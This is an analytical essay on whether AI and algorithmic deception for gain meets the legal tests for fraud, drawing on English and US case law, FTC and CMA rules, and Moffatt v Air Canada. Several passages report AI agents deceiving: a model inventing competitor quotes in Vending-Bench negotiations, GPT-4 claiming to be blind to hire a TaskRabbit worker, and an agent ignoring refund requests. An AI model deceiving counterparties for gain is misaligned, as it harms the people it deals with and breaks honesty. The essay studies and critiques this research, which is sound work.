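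A probe can test whether a system knows its claim is false, but not whether the claim was aimed at gain. If it worked, it could show that a sales agent represented the coat as leaky while calling it waterproof. Combining the probe with the guaranteed-sale experiment would be more informative. If the agent represented the coat as leaky in both groups but called it waterproof only when the sale was not guaranteed, neither ignorance nor a change of belief would explain the claim. A negative result from the probe would not rule out functional deception, which does not require the sender to know the truth.

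### Intent without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even some very simple learners can have intentions. A model-free agent learns by trial and error, without a model of the world to predict the results of its actions. Once training ends, it effectively looks up what to do in each situation. Ashton and Franklin compare this to System 1, psychologists' term for the fast, automatic side of human thinking.

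Ashton and Franklin apply a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which a person intends a result if he wants it, believes the act might produce it, and acts because of that belief. They substitute the agent's reward function for wanting. For the belief and acting on it, they substitute the fact that training made the action more likely because the action tended to produce the result. They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far. They also consider Duff's "test of failure", on which people intend an effect if they would regard their action as a failure without it. Some learning agents estimate how much reward to expect from each situation, so a result that falls short of the estimate could count as a kind of disappointment.

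Their comparison with human habits is less persuasive. An experienced driver changes gear intentionally without thinking about it, which shows that intentional action does not need fresh planning each time. But the philosopher Markus Schlosser, whose account they use, holds that such a habit must go back to a conscious intention, such as the driver's decision to learn to drive. A model-free agent may never have had one, so the comparison supports intention without planning but not without consciousness.

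Ashton and Franklin conclude, more usefully, that such agents can be called intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. For example, the CoinRun agent's behaviour on new levels suggests that its goal is to reach the right-hand wall, and only its training history reveals that it was rewarded for reaching a coin placed at that wall. Similarly, a model-free sales agent could not explain why it exaggerates, but its training data could show that exaggeration had raised its sales.

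### Lessons from ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, warn against reading too much into behaviour like this. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers thought they had taught apes to use sign language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting his signs. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim begged repeatedly for an orange. He had apparently learned to keep signing until he got what he wanted.

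Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. They object that this research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has vague theories, and uses words such as "pretend" and "know" where simpler explanations would do. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. Accounts often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. Loose definitions are common in neighbouring fields too. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) discusses 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which did not formally define deception.

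Summerfield and colleagues hold that an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. That would exclude the firefly and the sincere salesman, so part of their critique doesn't apply to functional deception. Nim's signing could be explained by the oranges it got him, and this undermined the claim that he had learned a language, because producing signs that get oranges is not the same as producing sentences. But if a chimpanzee learned to sign "hurt" when it was not hurt because its trainers responded with fruit, the same kind of explanation would show that the sign was functionally deceptive.

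Their demands for better evidence still apply in full. To find out why a model invents quotes in Vending-Bench, researchers could run many negotiations with the same model, varying whether the price is still open or already fixed and whether the instructions are neutral or tell the model to do whatever it takes. They would also include negotiations with an irrelevant guarantee, record their predictions in advance, and have people who do not know which condition each negotiation belongs to count the invented quotes. If the true rates were 20% with an open price and 5% with a fixed one, about 75 negotiations in each condition would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

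AgentDecept already meets some of these demands. It reports rates instead of anecdotes and pairs every task with a version without pressure. However, its judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested. The published rates for tasks with pressure also cannot, alone, show how much the pressure contributed.

Experiments like these measure how a system tends to behave. To explain one lie in a real sale, an investigator would need the same version of the model, with the same instructions, memory and conversation, and would have to rerun the sale many times with and without the guarantee. Even then, the investigator could only estimate the probability that this lie was for the money.

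## What must a person know or intend to commit fraud in law?

In English and American law, a false statement that brings in money is generally not fraud if the person who made it honestly believed it. A victim who sues for deceit has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not really believe it. In the United States, prosecutors have to prove an intent to defraud. In England, they have to prove both dishonesty and an intent to make a gain or cause a loss. Davis's definition leaves out mens rea, the state of mind that a crime requires, so anyone who wants the law to adopt that definition has to rebut the reasons for requiring it.

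### Two dealers with the same odometer

Suppose two dealers each sell a car whose odometer shows 60,000 miles too few. One dealer wound the odometer back, and the other doesn't know the reading is wrong. Both buyers overpay by the same amount. The sales differ only in what the dealers know, yet most people would want to punish the first dealer and ask the second only to return the money.

*Deception in Morality and Law* (Alexander and Sherwin, 2003) reviews several explanations of why lying is wrong. According to one, a liar distorts her victim's reasoning so that he acts for her ends instead of his own. If she profits, the result is close to theft. Someone who passes on an honest mistake does not use anyone this way.

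The English crime of fraud gives this view its best support. It requires neither a loss nor a deceived victim, as Collins notes, so the criminal differs from an honest person who is wrong in little besides what each knew and wanted.

The argument is weaker from the victim's perspective. An advertisement that survives because it misleads customers also makes them serve the seller's ends, whether or not anybody planned it. Deliberate lying may therefore be a separate wrong, but a misleading advertisement can interfere with a customer's choice in the same way even if nobody meant to deceive.

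### Three states of mind

The law of deceit took its modern form in two Victorian cases about companies raising money. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), Lord Justice Cotton of the Court of Appeal said a plaintiff must show that the defendants intended people to act on their statements, that the statements were untrue, and that the defendants either knew this or did not care whether they were true. The plaintiff must also show that he acted on the statements and suffered damage.

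Four years later, *Derry v Peek* (1889) settled what "did not care" meant. A tram company's prospectus said it had the right to use steam power, but it needed the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department, which allowed steam on only parts of the line. The company failed, and Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors. According to Quimbee's *Derry v. Peek*, the trial court dismissed his claim because the directors testified that they had expected to get full rights to use steam. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the directors had no reasonable grounds for that belief. The House of Lords, then the highest court, found for the directors.

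Lord Herschell held that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it in one of three states of mind:

- knowing that it is false
- without believing that it is true
- recklessly, not caring whether it is true or false

A dealer might say that a car's brakes are sound when they have failed. He may know that the statement is false, he may doubt it and so not believe it, or he may be reckless, having never looked at the brakes and not caring whether they work. Herschell treated recklessness as an example of lack of belief, because a person who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it.

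Honest belief therefore defeats a claim for deceit even if the belief is foolish. A lack of reasonable grounds can still be evidence that the speaker did not hold the belief. Motive is irrelevant. A director who knowingly misstates the company's rights commits deceit even if he is sure the investors will get rich.

According to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, the three-part test is still the foundation of the English law of deceit, although Parliament soon created a separate liability for company directors. Deceit therefore requires that the speaker wants people to act on the statement and does not honestly believe it, but the speaker need not wish to cheat anyone.

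### Intent and dishonesty in criminal law

The American mail and wire fraud statutes make it a crime to use the post or electronic communications for a "scheme or artifice to defraud", and courts require a specific intent to defraud. Buell (2006), in *Novel Criminal Fraud*, points out that this is nearly circular, because we have to know what counts as fraud before we can tell whether someone intended it. Replacing "defraud" with "mislead" would make the crime too broad, since most salespeople hope customers will form too favourable an impression. In practice, "intent" often means that the defendant knew what he was doing, and a defendant who relied in good faith on a lawyer's advice may lack it.

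Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by false representation if he makes a statement that is untrue or misleading and knows that it is, or might be. He must also act dishonestly and intend to make a gain or cause a loss. A seller who suspects that a claim is false therefore cannot escape liability by choosing not to check.

For 35 years, English juries used a two-part test from the 1982 case *R v Ghosh* to decide whether a defendant was dishonest. They asked whether ordinary honest people would consider the conduct dishonest and, if so, whether the defendant must have realised this. Because of the second question, a defendant was more likely to be acquitted the more warped his idea of honesty was.

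The UK Supreme Court rejected that second question in *Ivey v Genting* (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, had won about £7.7 million at a London casino. He pretended to be superstitious and persuaded the croupier to turn certain cards round, so that he could later recognise them by tiny irregularities on their backs. The casino refused to pay, and Ivey sued. He sincerely thought his method was legitimate, but the Court held that it was cheating. It added that a court should first establish what a person knew or believed about the facts, and then judge his conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people, whether or not he recognises that he has fallen below them.

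*Ivey* was a civil case, so its remarks on criminal law did not strictly bind criminal courts. In *R v Barton and Booth* (2020), the Court of Appeal adopted them. David Barton, who ran a care home, had obtained large sums from wealthy elderly residents with help from his manager, Rosemary Booth. The court upheld their convictions.

A person's beliefs still matter under the new test. The Supreme Court gave the example of a visitor from a country with free public transport who boards a bus without paying because he thinks buses are free in England too. He isn't dishonest, because if the buses were free, as he believes, he would owe nothing. But a passenger who knows there is a fare isn't excused by his belief that fares are immoral. English law now requires the defendant to be aware of certain facts, such as that a statement might be false, but not to know that he is doing wrong.

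### New schemes and consciousness of wrongdoing

Buell found that American courts look for awareness of wrongdoing when a scheme is new. In one of his examples, a commodities broker knew that a client was about to place an order large enough to move the price, and bought for himself first. No exchange rule specifically prohibited this. The appeal court upheld the fraud conviction, citing what the broker and his accomplice had done to hide the trades. They used an account with a deliberately obscure name, and the accomplice ordered its records deleted. The court saw no need to decide whether the same trades would have been criminal if the broker had made them openly.

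Buell calls such signs "badges of guilt". Lord Coke identified one in 1601, when he wrote in *Twyne's Case* that "secrecy is a mark of fraud". The debtor in that case had signed over his goods to one creditor. Openness can likewise count against a finding of fraud. Another appeal court overturned a conviction for manipulating a share price partly because the defendant had bought the shares conspicuously on the open market.

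Buell considers two justifications for this practice. One is that a defendant's guilty conscience is evidence of what the market regards as unacceptable. He finds this weak, because one trader may misjudge what others think. He prefers the second, which is that a person who knows others would condemn her conduct, and harms them by deception anyway, has chosen to wrong them. She is as blameworthy as someone who commits a kind of fraud that the law has already described, and she cannot complain that punishment took her by surprise. Awareness of wrongdoing is not enough by itself, though, since a man can betray a friend's secret, knowing that it is wrong, without committing fraud.

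People also hide things out of embarrassment or to protect business secrets, so concealment can mislead a court about intent. At the first trial of two executives accused of looting Tyco, some jurors inferred intent from their attempts at concealment, while others thought the men had spent the money too openly to be guilty. A jury convicted them at a retrial.

Another difficulty is that a person may deceive in a new way without noticing that anyone would object. Buell expects few such cases, because people who invent new schemes usually do so to get round the rules, and so know the rules exist. This assumes that somebody designed the scheme, but a sales filter can produce a new form of deception without anyone trying to evade anything, and it may leave no badges of guilt. Concealment by a trained system would also be harder to interpret, because training that penalises detected cheating can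 produce concealment without any awareness of wrongdoing.

### Could a test of function do the same work?

A functional test checks whether a false signal persists because misleading people benefits the sender. The most obvious purpose of the mental element is to separate fraud from error, and a functional test can do this when the sender makes thousands of statements and an investigator can vary the conditions. It is much less useful against a person who lies once. The first dealer in the odometer example is guilty the first time he winds back an odometer, before any success could have kept the practice going.

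The two tests also give different results in some cases. The tram company's directors needed investors, and their confidence about steam power helped attract those investors. If the directors kept this belief because it sold shares, the prospectus could have been functionally deceptive, but the House of Lords asked only whether they believed it.

Fair warning is more complicated because, as Buell explains, people value it for different reasons. The eighteenth-century reformer Cesare Beccaria wanted fixed laws partly so that citizens could calculate the consequences of breaking them. The criminal law scholar Herbert Packer thought that clear rules mainly stopped officials from punishing whomever they liked. A functional rule could serve both purposes if it told companies exactly which comparison to make, such as between sales with and without a doubtful claim. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart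 valued warning because it lets people choose whether to obey. A company that has never made the comparison may not know that a false claim drives its sales, in which case it has not chosen to profit from one. If it learns this and keeps the claim, it has the guilty knowledge, or mens rea, that the ordinary law requires, and the functional test would provide evidence of that knowledge rather than replace the requirement.

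A functional test cannot identify who deserves punishment, because knowing why a signal persists does not show whether anyone could be blamed for it. Buell proposes compensating victims of harmful deception in general, but punishing only those who knew they were doing wrong. A functional test could be used to decide compensation under that scheme, although *Derry v Peek* rules it out as a basis for the tort of deceit.

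The remaining reason is to protect honest speech. Lord Diplock gave a version of it in *Horrocks v Lowe*, a defamation case quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for recklessness with the truth?*. On some occasions, English law protects people who make damaging false statements if they positively believe them. Diplock held that a person who publishes "without considering or caring" whether a statement is true loses this protection. Someone who believes the statement keeps it, even if they formed the belief carelessly or irrationally, because the protection has to serve ordinary people, many of whom form their beliefs badly.

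A functional test would expose some of these speakers to fraud claims. For example, a charity worker might sincerely overstate how many lives a donation saves, and keep using the figure because donors respond to it. If she risked a fraud claim, she might stop quoting figures, even accurate ones. Fear of liability would not affect software, though it might affect a company that uses it. A rule limited to sales claims that software generates and nobody checks would deter honest speech much less often.

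### Is a text generator reckless?

Herschell's third state of mind seems to fit a language model well. The model produces a sentence because its training made that sentence likely in the context. If it has no beliefs, it cannot honestly believe what it states or care whether it is true. One might conclude that all its false statements are reckless in the sense of *Derry v Peek*, and that nobody would need to prove the model knew anything.

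But on this reading, every accidental error by a machine would satisfy the mental element, which would then no longer separate fraud from mistake. A broken odometer, for example, doesn't believe the mileage it displays, yet nobody would call it reckless. Herschell was describing people, who are able to believe what they say but sometimes don't.

Many lawyers would add that recklessness requires a mind aware of a risk. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, illustrates this with the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour. She had been warned repeatedly, and the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents. The state's highest court held that the kind of murder charged required her to be aware that she was endangering life. In an earlier case, a jury acquitted Ford of reckless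 homicide after three people died in a Pinto, although prosecutors argued that its executives had known that the car's fuel tank was dangerous.

Those cases concern deaths, and recklessness in deceit is not quite the same. Diplock's phrase "without considering" covers a person who never thinks about the risk that his statement is false, so the third state is closer to a text generator than the criminal cases suggest. Even so, a dealer who vouches for brakes he has never looked at knows that he hasn't looked. Alexander and Sherwin define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false but wants the audience to think he believes. The careless dealer comes close to this, because he gives the false impression that he has a view about the brakes and could notice this if he thought about it. A text generator gives the same impression but may have no capacity to notice it.

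Such systems may have beliefs. The study that introduced the "Bullshit Index" compared models' claims with the models' own estimates of what was true. If those estimates count as beliefs, a model that makes a claim it rates as very improbable resembles Herschell's first speaker, who knows the statement is false. A model whose claims don't depend on its estimates resembles his third, who doesn't care whether the statement is true.

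Recklessness could be defined functionally, without reference to belief. A system would be reckless if it would have made a claim whether or not it was true, and if it makes the claim because doing so brings in money. A broken odometer fails the second condition. This test would be workable for systems that make many statements, but it would be a new legal rule, because Herschell's test depends on honest belief.

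### The advertisement chosen by sales

Davis's wolf-bite advertisement, which a language model wrote and a sales filter selected, clearly has four of the eight elements below. Whether it has the other four depends on what people at the company knew or believed.

| Element | Where the law requires it | In the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | Deceit and Fraud Act | Present |
| Intent that customers act on it | Deceit | Present, since the company published it to sell the product |
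| Reliance and damage | Deceit | Present |
| Intent to make a gain or cause a loss | Fraud Act | Present |
| Knowledge of falsity, or no honest belief | Deceit | Depends on who approved it |
| Knowledge that it is or might be untrue or misleading | Fraud Act | Missing, unless someone suspected it |
| Dishonesty by ordinary standards | Fraud Act | Depends on what the people involved believed |
| Intent to defraud | US mail and wire fraud | Missing |

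A company charged with fraud in the United States has a good defence if no human consciously intended to deceive anyone, unless someone there deliberately avoided learning the truth, which courts can treat as knowledge. The defence is weaker against a customer's claim for deceit.

Suppose a manager called Ana read the winning advertisement and believed it. *Derry v Peek* protects her because her belief was honest, however gullible she was. Her colleague Ben published it without reading it, knowing that the filter measured only sales. He wanted customers to act on whatever it said and had no belief about wolf bites, which puts him close to Herschell's third state. If he replied that he trusted the software to write only true things, a court would have to decide whether that trust amounts to an honest belief in a claim he never saw. The reply would be hard to accept if he knew that such programs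 often invent claims. He would then also have known that the advertisement might be untrue, which is the knowledge the Fraud Act requires.

The defence is strongest if the company divides the work. One employee chooses the model, another sets up the filter, a third pays for the advertising space, and the software publishes the winner automatically. Each employee may honestly believe that someone else checks the claims. The customer then cannot identify one person who both made the false statement and did not honestly believe it.

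## Where does the law act on fraud or deception without proof of intent?

A company that escapes a claim for deceit by dividing up the work can still be liable under other rules. American securities and bankruptcy law treat some conduct as fraud because of its effect. Other laws in the United States, Britain and Canada cover misleading statements without calling them fraud.

### Conduct that "operates as a fraud"

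Section 17(a) of the US Securities Act of 1933 applies to anyone who offers or sells securities, such as shares. It prohibits three things:

- employing "any device, scheme, or artifice to defraud"
- obtaining money or property "by means of any untrue statement of a material fact", or by leaving out a fact that would stop a statement from misleading
- engaging in a practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud or deceit upon the purchaser"

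The U.S. Supreme Court's *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980) settled which of these securities-fraud provisions require proof of scienter, or intent to deceive. Two salesmen at a brokerage had told investors that a lawn-care company called Lawn-A-Mat would have a new small car on the market within six weeks. The company had no such plans and was losing money. Its lawyer twice called the salesmen's supervisor, Aaron, to complain. Aaron promised that the false statements would stop, but did little more than pass the complaint on to one of the salesmen. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities market, asked for an injunction against him.

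The Court based its decision on the wording of each limb. "Device", "scheme" and "artifice" all suggest that someone knows what he is doing, so the first limb requires scienter. Nothing in the second limb suggests such a requirement, and the third concerns the effect on investors, not the culpability of the person responsible. The SEC therefore does not have to prove scienter under the second or third limb.

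The second limb comes close to algorithmic fraud, since it covers an untrue statement that brings in money, whether or not the seller knew it was untrue. But it can also cover an isolated error, because it applies regardless of why the statement is in use. The appeal court had held that proof of negligence was enough, and the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the SEC could win without proving negligence.

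The SEC's general anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, also prohibits any practice that "operates or would operate as a fraud", but the Court held that it requires scienter, including when investors sue for damages. The SEC made the rule under a 1934 Act that covers only "manipulative or deceptive" devices, and a rule cannot go further than the Act that authorises it. *Aaron* is therefore better evidence of how Congress drafted one section than of a general principle that fraud needs no intent.

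### Advisers with unconscious motives

*Aaron* drew on an earlier decision about investment advisers, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963). The firm sent a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, it bought shares, recommended them as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose within days. It didn't tell its subscribers about these trades. The SEC asked the courts to make the firm disclose them. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money.

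The Supreme Court reversed this decision. A 1940 law prohibits investment advisers from any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. Congress had passed it after an SEC study in which a leading adviser emphasized "subconscious" motives. In the Court's view, Congress wanted to expose any conflict of interest that might bias an adviser "consciously or unconsciously". An adviser who profits from a quick rise in price may prefer shares that will rise quickly, and still believe he is choosing what is best for his clients.

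This resembles Davis's account of people whose errors serve them without their noticing. But the Court made intent irrelevant rather than attributing a hidden intent to the adviser, and it left clients to judge the advice once they knew about the trades.

Two features of the case limit how far its reasoning extends. First, the SEC was asking only for an order requiring disclosure, which the Court called a "mild prophylactic". Courts of equity, which traditionally granted such orders, had always used "fraud" more broadly than the courts that awarded damages. Second, advisers are fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, while a car dealer normally owes a buyer no such duty.

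Neither case tested the rule on an innocent defendant. The trial court found that Aaron knew the salesmen were lying, and the Supreme Court noted that the advisory firm had concealed its trades on purpose. A court might be more reluctant to call a deception fraud if nobody at the firm had known about it.

### Fraud without deception

Bankruptcy law treats some conduct as fraud because of its effect or circumstances, without proof of intent to deceive. This is called constructive fraud. Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a trustee, who collects property for a bankrupt debtor's creditors, can undo certain transfers the debtor made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. These include transfers made with actual intent to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. The trustee can also undo a transfer if the debtor received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for it and was insolvent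 at the time or became insolvent as a result. The trustee does not have to show intent in this second case, according to the law firm Kirkland.

Suppose a builder owes $50,000 and owns only a van worth $10,000. He sells the van to his brother for $1,000, sincerely expecting a new contract to rescue the business. The contract never comes, and he goes bankrupt a year later. The trustee can recover the van, although the builder has not deceived anyone. According to an official note in the U.S. Code, a buyer who paid something and acted in good faith gets a lien, so the brother would have a $1,000 claim on the van.

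Disputes about such transfers are largely about figures, as in two 2025 rulings summarised by ABI. In *Miranda v. TLB 2019 LLC*, the gap between a property's valuation and its price in a tax lien sale showed that the debtor had not received reasonably equivalent value. In *Schwartz v. Halwani*, the transfer stood because the debtor was solvent. But in *BFP v. Resolution Trust Corp* (1994), the Supreme Court refused to compare foreclosure sale prices with open-market prices, because property is worth less when it must be sold under foreclosure rules.

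A related section of the U.S. Code (2009), on debts to the federal government, calls these transfers "fraudulent" on the basis of value and insolvency alone. They meet only half of Davis's definition, because resources move but nobody has to send a false signal, and the debtor who supposedly commits the fraud ends up poorer. Constructive fraud shows that lawyers will use the word without a guilty mind, but it is weak support for a theory of deception because they also use it where there is no deception.

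### What a reasonable consumer would believe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It set out its test for deception in a policy statement (FTC, 1983) and later repeated it (FTC, 2016). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the seller intended to mislead anyone, or that the practice actually deceived a customer.

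Some misunderstandings do not make a claim legally deceptive. A baker can sell "Danish pastry", for example, even though a few people may believe that it all comes from Denmark. But sellers can't excuse every claim as harmless exaggeration. When one company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the defence that this was mere sales talk, because the phrase made the company's other, highly inflated claims more believable. The FTC also considers the audience. If a company advertises a supposed cure to terminally ill people, the FTC judges the advertisement by its likely effect on an ordinary member of that group.

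This approach avoids measuring the beliefs of actual receivers, which caused difficulty in the theory of signals. It also doesn't require knowing the signal's history, such as why the sales filter selected the wolf-bite advertisement. That advertisement would probably meet the test on its wording alone, because it makes an express claim about health, and the FTC presumes that such claims are material.

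The seller's incentives do affect which cases the FTC brings. It looks closely before acting over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who needs repeat customers has little to gain by misleading them. This is similar to functional reasoning about when deception benefits the deceiver, but the FTC uses it to decide where deception is likely, not to define it.

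### Paying for a careless statement

Under *Derry v Peek*, a person who honestly believes a false statement is not liable for deceit, even if the belief is foolish. Section 2(1) of the *Misrepresentation Act 1967*, which applies in England and Wales, removes much of that protection between the parties to a contract. If one party's false statement leads the other into the contract and causes a loss, the party who made it must pay damages as if it had been fraudulent, unless he proves that he believed it on reasonable grounds until the contract was made.

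This change in the burden of proof could matter for AI agents. The café's agent, for example, invented a competitor's quote and saved $600 on coffee. If English law applied and the agent's message counted as the café's own, the supplier could claim its loss unless the café proved that it reasonably believed the quote was real. The owner didn't know the agent had mentioned a quote, so had no such belief to prove. That ignorance would count against the café here, although it would help against a claim for deceit.

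A guide from Oxford University Press notes that courts, controversially, calculate damages under section 2(1) by the generous rules for fraud, and calls this the "fiction of fraud". The fraud is fictional because the section applies even though the statement "was not made fraudulently". Parliament gave victims of careless statements the remedy for fraud without classing the speaker's conduct as fraud.

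Even if a speaker proves that his belief was reasonable, the other party can often cancel a contract that results from his innocent misrepresentation. Under section 2(2) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a court can award damages instead. Estates Gazette's *Damages in lieu of rescission* describes this as the only way to obtain damages under the Act when the victim cannot establish negligence. Consumers are likely to have stronger rights under newer legislation, according to Which?'s *Misrepresentation Act 1967*.

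A Canadian tribunal applied a different rule about carelessness to a chatbot's answer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a reduced bereavement fare on Air Canada's website. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price and applied for the reduction within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

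In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) held that Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all five and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. The airline was negligent because it did not take reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, so the claim did not depend on whether the chatbot had any knowledge or intent.

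The false answer brought in money, because Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. But nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot gave this answer because such answers sold tickets. On the known facts, this was not algorithmic fraud, but Moffatt still recovered the loss.

The case carries little weight as a precedent. In a message to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow a fixed program.

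### Consumer law and AI agents

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. In it, the CMA tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. They should test agents before using them, check their work regularly and correct problems quickly. If an agent processes refunds, for example, someone should review its exchanges with customers to make sure it respects their legal rights. So a business whose agent ignored refund requests, as Claude Opus 5 did in Vending-Bench, could break the law without sending any false signal.

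RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* notes that the CMA's guidance is not legally binding but indicates what the CMA will expect. The binding rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Mondaq's *Moving At Pace* explains that a misleading practice breaches the Act if it is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision about a purchase that she would not otherwise have made. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first, and can order compensation.

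*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under these powers by October 2026. In the six months since April, it had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026), the largest of three fines that October was £4.8 million, imposed on a homeware supplier. The supplier's website displayed countdown timers for special offers, but many products stayed at the same price or became cheaper after the deadline.

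A countdown timer is a simple automatic sender, and the company paid because its signal was false. But the three October cases concerned timers, pre-ticked boxes and a missing joining fee, not AI agents. When Meta launched its personal AI agent Muse in Britain in November, the CMA (2026) repeated that the same consumer protection rules apply to such products as to any others. We can still only predict how it would treat an agent that invents claims by itself.

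### Which remedies require a guilty mind?

The mental state that the law requires depends heavily on what the victim or the authorities are asking for.

| Remedy | Mental state required | Where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the deal | None | Undervalued transfers by insolvent debtors; contracts after an innocent misrepresentation |
| Compensation | No honest belief | Deceit |
| Compensation | Carelessness | Negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* |
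| Compensation | None for the victim to prove, but the speaker escapes by proving a reasonable belief | Misrepresentation Act, section 2(1) |
| Injunction | Scienter | Section 17(a), first limb |
| Injunction | No scienter | Section 17(a), second and third limbs; undisclosed trades by investment advisers |
| Civil penalty | None, if the practice is likely to mislead the average consumer | UK consumer law |
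| Prison | Dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be false or misleading, and intent to make a gain or cause a loss | Fraud Act 2006 |
| Prison | Intent to defraud | US mail and wire fraud |

Intent can still matter where the table lists it as not required. In *Aaron*, the Supreme Court said that past intentional wrongdoing is an important factor in judging whether someone is likely to break the law again, and so whether to grant an injunction. A criminal court may also treat the same breach differently. In *Capital Gains*, the Court stressed that it was not dealing with a prosecution, for which the 1940 Act requires a "willful" violation. The last two rows cover only crimes of fraud, and other crimes can also involve misleading people. Mondaq notes, for example, that British consumer law has criminal sanctions for certain breaches.

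### Is the functional definition already law?

These rules depend on a false signal's likely effect, the speaker's care or the fairness of a price, and most would apply equally to a signal that misled people by accident. None contains a functional definition of fraud, because such a definition would depend on why the false signal persists.

It is safer to infer only that many victims of algorithmic fraud already have a remedy. This inference is most convincing where the aim is to repair harm, since returning a buyer's money does not label anyone a criminal. A functional test could even put the buyer at a disadvantage, because she would have to show why the false claim stayed in use, whereas she can now recover her money without knowing anything about the seller's sales data.

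The inference is weakest for prison, where English and American fraud law still requires a guilty mind. Civil penalties fall between prison and refunds. The £4.8 million fine included no order to compensate customers, possibly because their losses were hard to calculate, so it is difficult to describe as repair. The company could object that it was penalised without proof that anyone meant to mislead. Evidence that the timers stayed on the site because they raised sales would partly answer that objection by distinguishing a profitable practice from a technical fault. A functional test might therefore be more useful for setting the size of a fine than for deciding who gets a refund.

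The rules also depend on there being a person or company to hold liable. Section 17(a) applies to "any person", the Misrepresentation Act to a party to a contract, and the CMA's guidance to businesses. A customer whose money went to an AI agent that kept it for itself would still need to find a person or company to sue.

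## Who answers in law when a company or its software deceives for gain?

Courts convict companies of fraud although a company has no mind of its own. They do this by attribution, treating the acts or knowledge of another party, usually an employee, as the company's. Attribution works when at least one employee knew about the deception. But an AI agent can deceive people on a company's behalf without any employee knowing, which leaves no guilty knowledge to attribute to the company. No court appears to have convicted an AI system of fraud or ordered one to compensate a victim.

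### How a company acquires a guilty mind

In American federal law, a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Prosecutors must show that at least one employee satisfied every element of the crime, including the mental element (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026, *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*). For example, a jury convicted the painting company Alpha along with Stamatios Kousisis, the manager who had made its false promises. English prosecutors traditionally had to prove that someone who controlled the company, such as a director, had a guilty mind. Since December 2023, fraud by a senior manager acting within his authority has been enough to make the company liable.

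Posner (2008), a federal appeal judge, used a series of examples in *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* to explore the limits of attribution. Shareholders were suing Tellabs, which made equipment for fibre-optic networks. Its chief executive had repeatedly announced strong demand for its two main products. The complaint alleged that Tellabs was meanwhile sending customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of the older product that they had not ordered, and had shipped none of the newer one. The court had to decide whether these allegations supported a strong inference that the company had scienter.

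| How a false figure reaches the public | Does the company have scienter? |
|---|---|
| An employee makes a slip, and executives repeat the figure in good faith | No |
| An employee inflates the figure to hide his own embezzlement | No, because he is not acting for the company |
| An employee inflates the figure to help the company | Probably, though the court did not have to decide |
| General Motors announces that it sold a million SUVs in a year when it sold none | Yes, by inference |

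Posner thought collective intent was a coherent idea. A panel of judges can intend the decision its members agree on, even though it has no single mind. But he worried that a false statement from a large company may result from many small acts, none of them dishonest. Holding the company guilty would then attribute to it a state of mind that none of its employees had.

In the General Motors example, the shareholders do not need to name the guilty official, because a claim that dramatic would have needed approval from people who knew enough about the company to see that it was false. Posner similarly found it "exceedingly unlikely" that Tellabs's statements were careless mistakes, because they concerned its most important products.

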